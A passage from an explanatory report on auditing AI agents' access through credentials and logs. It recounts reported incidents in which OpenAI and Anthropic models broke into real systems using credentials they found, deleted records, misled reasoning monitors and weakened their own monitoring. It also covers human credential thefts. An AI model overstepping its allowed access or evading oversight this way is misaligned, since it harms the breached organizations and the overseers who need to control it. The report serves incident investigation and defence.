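An auditor should therefore treat legally required logs as a possible source of evidence and test them like any other logs. A retailer's PCI DSS logs may be detailed enough to support a claim about card data, but they don't cover its payroll database. The company has to write its own requirements for that database. Version 5 of its payroll rule could require the database to log every read, an outside firm to hold the checkpoints, and the company to keep the logs and checkpoints for 13 months. The company could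 write the same terms into its contract with the agent's vendor, which would bind the vendor to them even without a standard.

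## What credentials and logs showed in real incidents

The invoice company's records for March are invented and as complete as the example needs, but investigators of real incidents have had to work with whatever records existed. This section covers break-ins by OpenAI's agents at an Australian government service and at the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, a series of break-ins by Anthropic's models during security tests, and two thefts by human attackers. All of these incidents became public because somebody noticed them, so they don't show how often agents exceed their access undetected.

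### An agent in a Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing an internal model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find how much the government spent per head on skin medicines in different communities in the state of Victoria. OpenAI meant the model to use published statistics, but the model had trouble finding them and gained non-public access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, runs that website. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company's later statement.

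OpenAI told the agency by email that its agent had entered the portal "without a private account or password", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). An auditor who had checked every credential the agent held would have found none for the portal, and might have wrongly concluded that the agent could not get in. If an agent has open internet access, evidence that it cannot get into a system has to cover the network as well as the agent's permissions.

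Most of what the public knows about the agent's actions comes from OpenAI's review of its own records. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported on 25 September that neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs. Martin's news outlet examined archived copies of the website and found that its code directed visitors to an address that required no login, so the agent may have reached the data without bypassing any restriction. That wouldn't explain why, according to OpenAI's email, the model also read parts of internal program files and created a test file on the server. The agency's security staff had confirmed a vulnerability by 15 September. Without the logs, outsiders couldn't tell which of the agent's requests followed the site's own code and which exploited a flaw.

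OpenAI's account of what the agent took also changed. The email of 10 September reported "no evidence" that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. On 28 September, OpenAI apologized for the unauthorized access in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and the findings that Gibson reproduces from it list credentials among what the model retrieved. iTnews also reported this in *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal*. OpenAI's summary of its findings doesn't cover what the credentials gave access to or whether the model used them. If Services Australia relied on the email, it had no reason to replace the credentials for another 18 days.

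The later statement says in one place that the model did not access individual patient records, and in another that the review "to date" had found no evidence of such access. A log search supports only the second, weaker claim unless the logs are known to be complete.

### Keys that nobody had listed

OpenAI's review also found activity at three other Australian sites. At the Victorian Agency for Health Information, agents came across an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey statistics and details of the reporting system's configuration. Nobody had issued the key to the agents, so a list of the credentials OpenAI had given them would not have included it. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this information should have been accessible, because that depends on the Victorian agency's access policies. Even with a complete log of the queries, an investigator would need those policies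 to determine whether the queries broke a rule.

The crime statistics bureau in New South Wales has a public mapping tool that gives visitors' browsers credentials to request data. When OpenAI's model made requests through the tool, the bureau's system returned configuration data, operational jobs and logs. The bureau intended visitors to use the credentials, but the credentials apparently gave access to more than the map needs.

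Agents fetched statistics from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare partly through outside browsing and download services. OpenAI reports that the material appears to have been public and that separate attempts to get past access controls failed. The institute's log may show the addresses of those services instead of OpenAI's, which would make the two organizations' records hard to match.

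The Hugging Face break-in involved more credentials of this kind. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. GMX's *OpenAI reveals rogue AI attempted to hack other companies* quotes OpenAI as later adding that the models had used publicly exposed credentials to access "four accounts on four services". eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reported this on 30 July. According to GMX, OpenAI did not identify the organizations involved, so outsiders can't ask them for logs to check OpenAI's count.

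Keeping issued keys in a broker does not stop an agent from using keys it finds, like these, unless the operator also limits the agent's connections and has the broker reject credentials that the agent adds.

Human thieves exploited the same weakness in August 2025. They had stolen tokens belonging to Drift, Salesloft's chat product, which businesses connect to their customer records in Salesforce. For about ten days they used the tokens to export data from hundreds of businesses' Salesforce accounts. Google's threat-intelligence team reported on 26 August that the thieves then searched the exported data for more secrets, such as cloud keys and passwords. The internet company Cloudflare searched its own stolen data, mainly customer support cases, and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens. It replaced them all and found no sign of misuse.

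A business that listed every credential in its vault would have missed the ones its customers had typed into support requests. It might also have considered the Drift connection safe because it had approved it.

The logs were more useful in this case than in many others because Salesforce kept them outside the control of whoever held the Drift token. The thieves deleted the export jobs they had created, but according to Google this did not affect the logs, so customers could still look up what data had left their accounts.

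### A stolen key and no record of the theft

In May and June 2023, hackers whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email belonging to 22 organizations and more than 500 people. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated major security failures, reported in 2024 that the hackers had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and still accepted in 2023. The key let them make their own login tokens, which could not appear in a list of the tokens Microsoft had issued.

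The key was for consumer accounts, but because of a validation flaw, Microsoft's business email accepted it too. The payroll database that checks a token's signature but not its audience has a similar flaw. A mailbox's permission history would have been accurate and complete, but it would not have shown the hackers' access.

The US State Department discovered the intrusion using a log of when someone opened email messages. At the time, Microsoft offered that log only to customers with its more expensive licenses, so a customer on a cheaper plan could have had the same intruder in its mailboxes without a record to detect it. Microsoft later made more logging available at no extra charge.

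Nobody has established how the hackers got the key. Microsoft said it did not have logs that could show the theft because of its retention policies. In a September 2023 post, it said the key had probably leaked in a file saved after a software crash, but it never found such a file containing the key. Microsoft told the board in November that the post was inaccurate, but did not correct it until March 2024. The email log could show that the hackers had read messages, but only older logs from a different system could have shown how they got the key.

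### Offline in the prompt, online in fact

The incident at Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes tests in which a model had to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Every prompt in the affected tests stated that the model had no internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests. The models broke into the systems of real organizations.

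Neither company knew about the open connection until July. Trying once to connect to an outside address from inside the test environment would have revealed it, and Anthropic agrees that checking all internet routes beforehand would have helped. A reviewer who read only the prompts would have seen a clear restriction and had no reason to doubt it.

The credentials in these break-ins belonged to the victims. In one incident, the model extracted credentials for a company's applications and infrastructure. In another, it obtained a security company's credentials and used them to get further into that company's systems. In a third, it found credentials that a company had left exposed. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular could have included these credentials in a list of what the models could use.

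Anthropic's transcripts, which record each model's written reasoning and tool calls, already contained evidence of the intrusions. The first two organizations Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions and learned of them from Anthropic, the party responsible. A resource's own log is of little help if its owner doesn't examine it or can't recognize the visitor.

Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. That search, done by an AI agent, missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff came across those transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The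 wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding the known incidents again is a useful check on the method, but only for incidents that resemble them. A break-in that left none of the signs that the first pass looked for would not have reached the second. In this case the transcripts survived and the failure was in choosing which ones to read, so an auditor who is told that a search found nothing should ask how the operator selected the records. METR's investigation gives an outside group wide access to transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks, but it will still depend largely on records that Anthropic wrote and kept.

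In July, Anthropic reported that four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 had gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In September, after further review, it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of why the models had attacked real systems. It first wrote that they believed they were in a simulation, a belief that appeared repeatedly in their written reasoning. In September it concluded that the reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that Anthropic should not have based such strong claims on the models' own statements. Researchers had restarted Claude Mythos 5, the model they were most concerned about, from points in the middle of its run and made it clearer that the internet was real. Its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

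A model's reasoning can also mislead automated reviewers. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught the behavior reliably. Tool calls and victims' records are much stronger evidence about access than the model's account of why it acted.

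In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model used it to take unauthorized actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Searching for unexpected internet connections worked for Anthropic's own incidents, but it wouldn't have identified this one, because the institute had authorized the connection, though not everything the model did with it.

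### From the record to the people affected

In both companies' cases, a record of the access existed long before the affected organizations heard about it:

| Incident | Access | Operator identified it | Affected organizations notified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April 2026 at the earliest | 24 July | From 27 July |
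| Anthropic, fourth incident | January 2026 | August | By September; exact date not given |

The Medicare dates are in Australian time. Some accounts give 18 June, the date in the United States at the time. An investigator who searched the portal's log for the wrong day might have found nothing.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to identify the access and at least another 29 days to report it. The rest of the delay was on the Australian side. OpenAI wrote to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, and Services Australia's staff opened the email about 36 hours later, during a daily check. The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learned of it nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI had offered supporting evidence from the start, but the agency did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent,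 Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that summarizes press coverage.

After delays like these, the second record may no longer exist. A website that kept its access logs for 60 days would have deleted the entries for 19 June about three weeks before OpenAI's email arrived, leaving only the operator's evidence and nothing to check it against. An organization that expects agents to visit its systems therefore needs to keep its logs for longer than operators take to report a problem, which was at least seven months in Anthropic's fourth case.

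Anthropic began its review on a Thursday, identified the first three incidents on Friday and notified those involved on Monday. Most of the delay came before the review, when nobody was reading the transcripts. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that real-time monitoring would have revealed the problem sooner.

OpenAI also noticed the Hugging Face break-in late, taking a week according to sources cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. By then, the sources said, the threat was under control and the FBI knew about it. OpenAI afterwards added monitoring that assesses an agent's whole sequence of actions instead of each step separately. Stephen Casper, a public policy scholar at Harvard, told Scientific American that such oversight should be standard. Each of an agent's requests can look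 harmless, as a single purchase order lookup does, even when the sequence shows that the agent is searching for a way in.

People outside a company sometimes find what it has missed or not yet disclosed. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, had identified more websites where agents had taken unauthorized actions. The agents seemed to be OpenAI's, but this attribution is weaker than one based on an operator's own records, because outside researchers see the traces an agent leaves in public and usually can't look up the run that produced them.

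In October 2026, OpenAI also reported that some agents had weakened their own monitoring, which is a good reason not to give agents access to log settings.

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure to the government "inadequate". It also found that the government's procedures worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed to identify an incident of this kind. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, and the company admitted that it had handled the incident badly, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

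The review recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. If the time limit ran from when the operator identified an incident, OpenAI's 29 days would count towards it, but the preceding 54 would not. An operator that rarely read its logs would find few incidents to report. A rule that also required regular log reviews would cover both parts of the delay.
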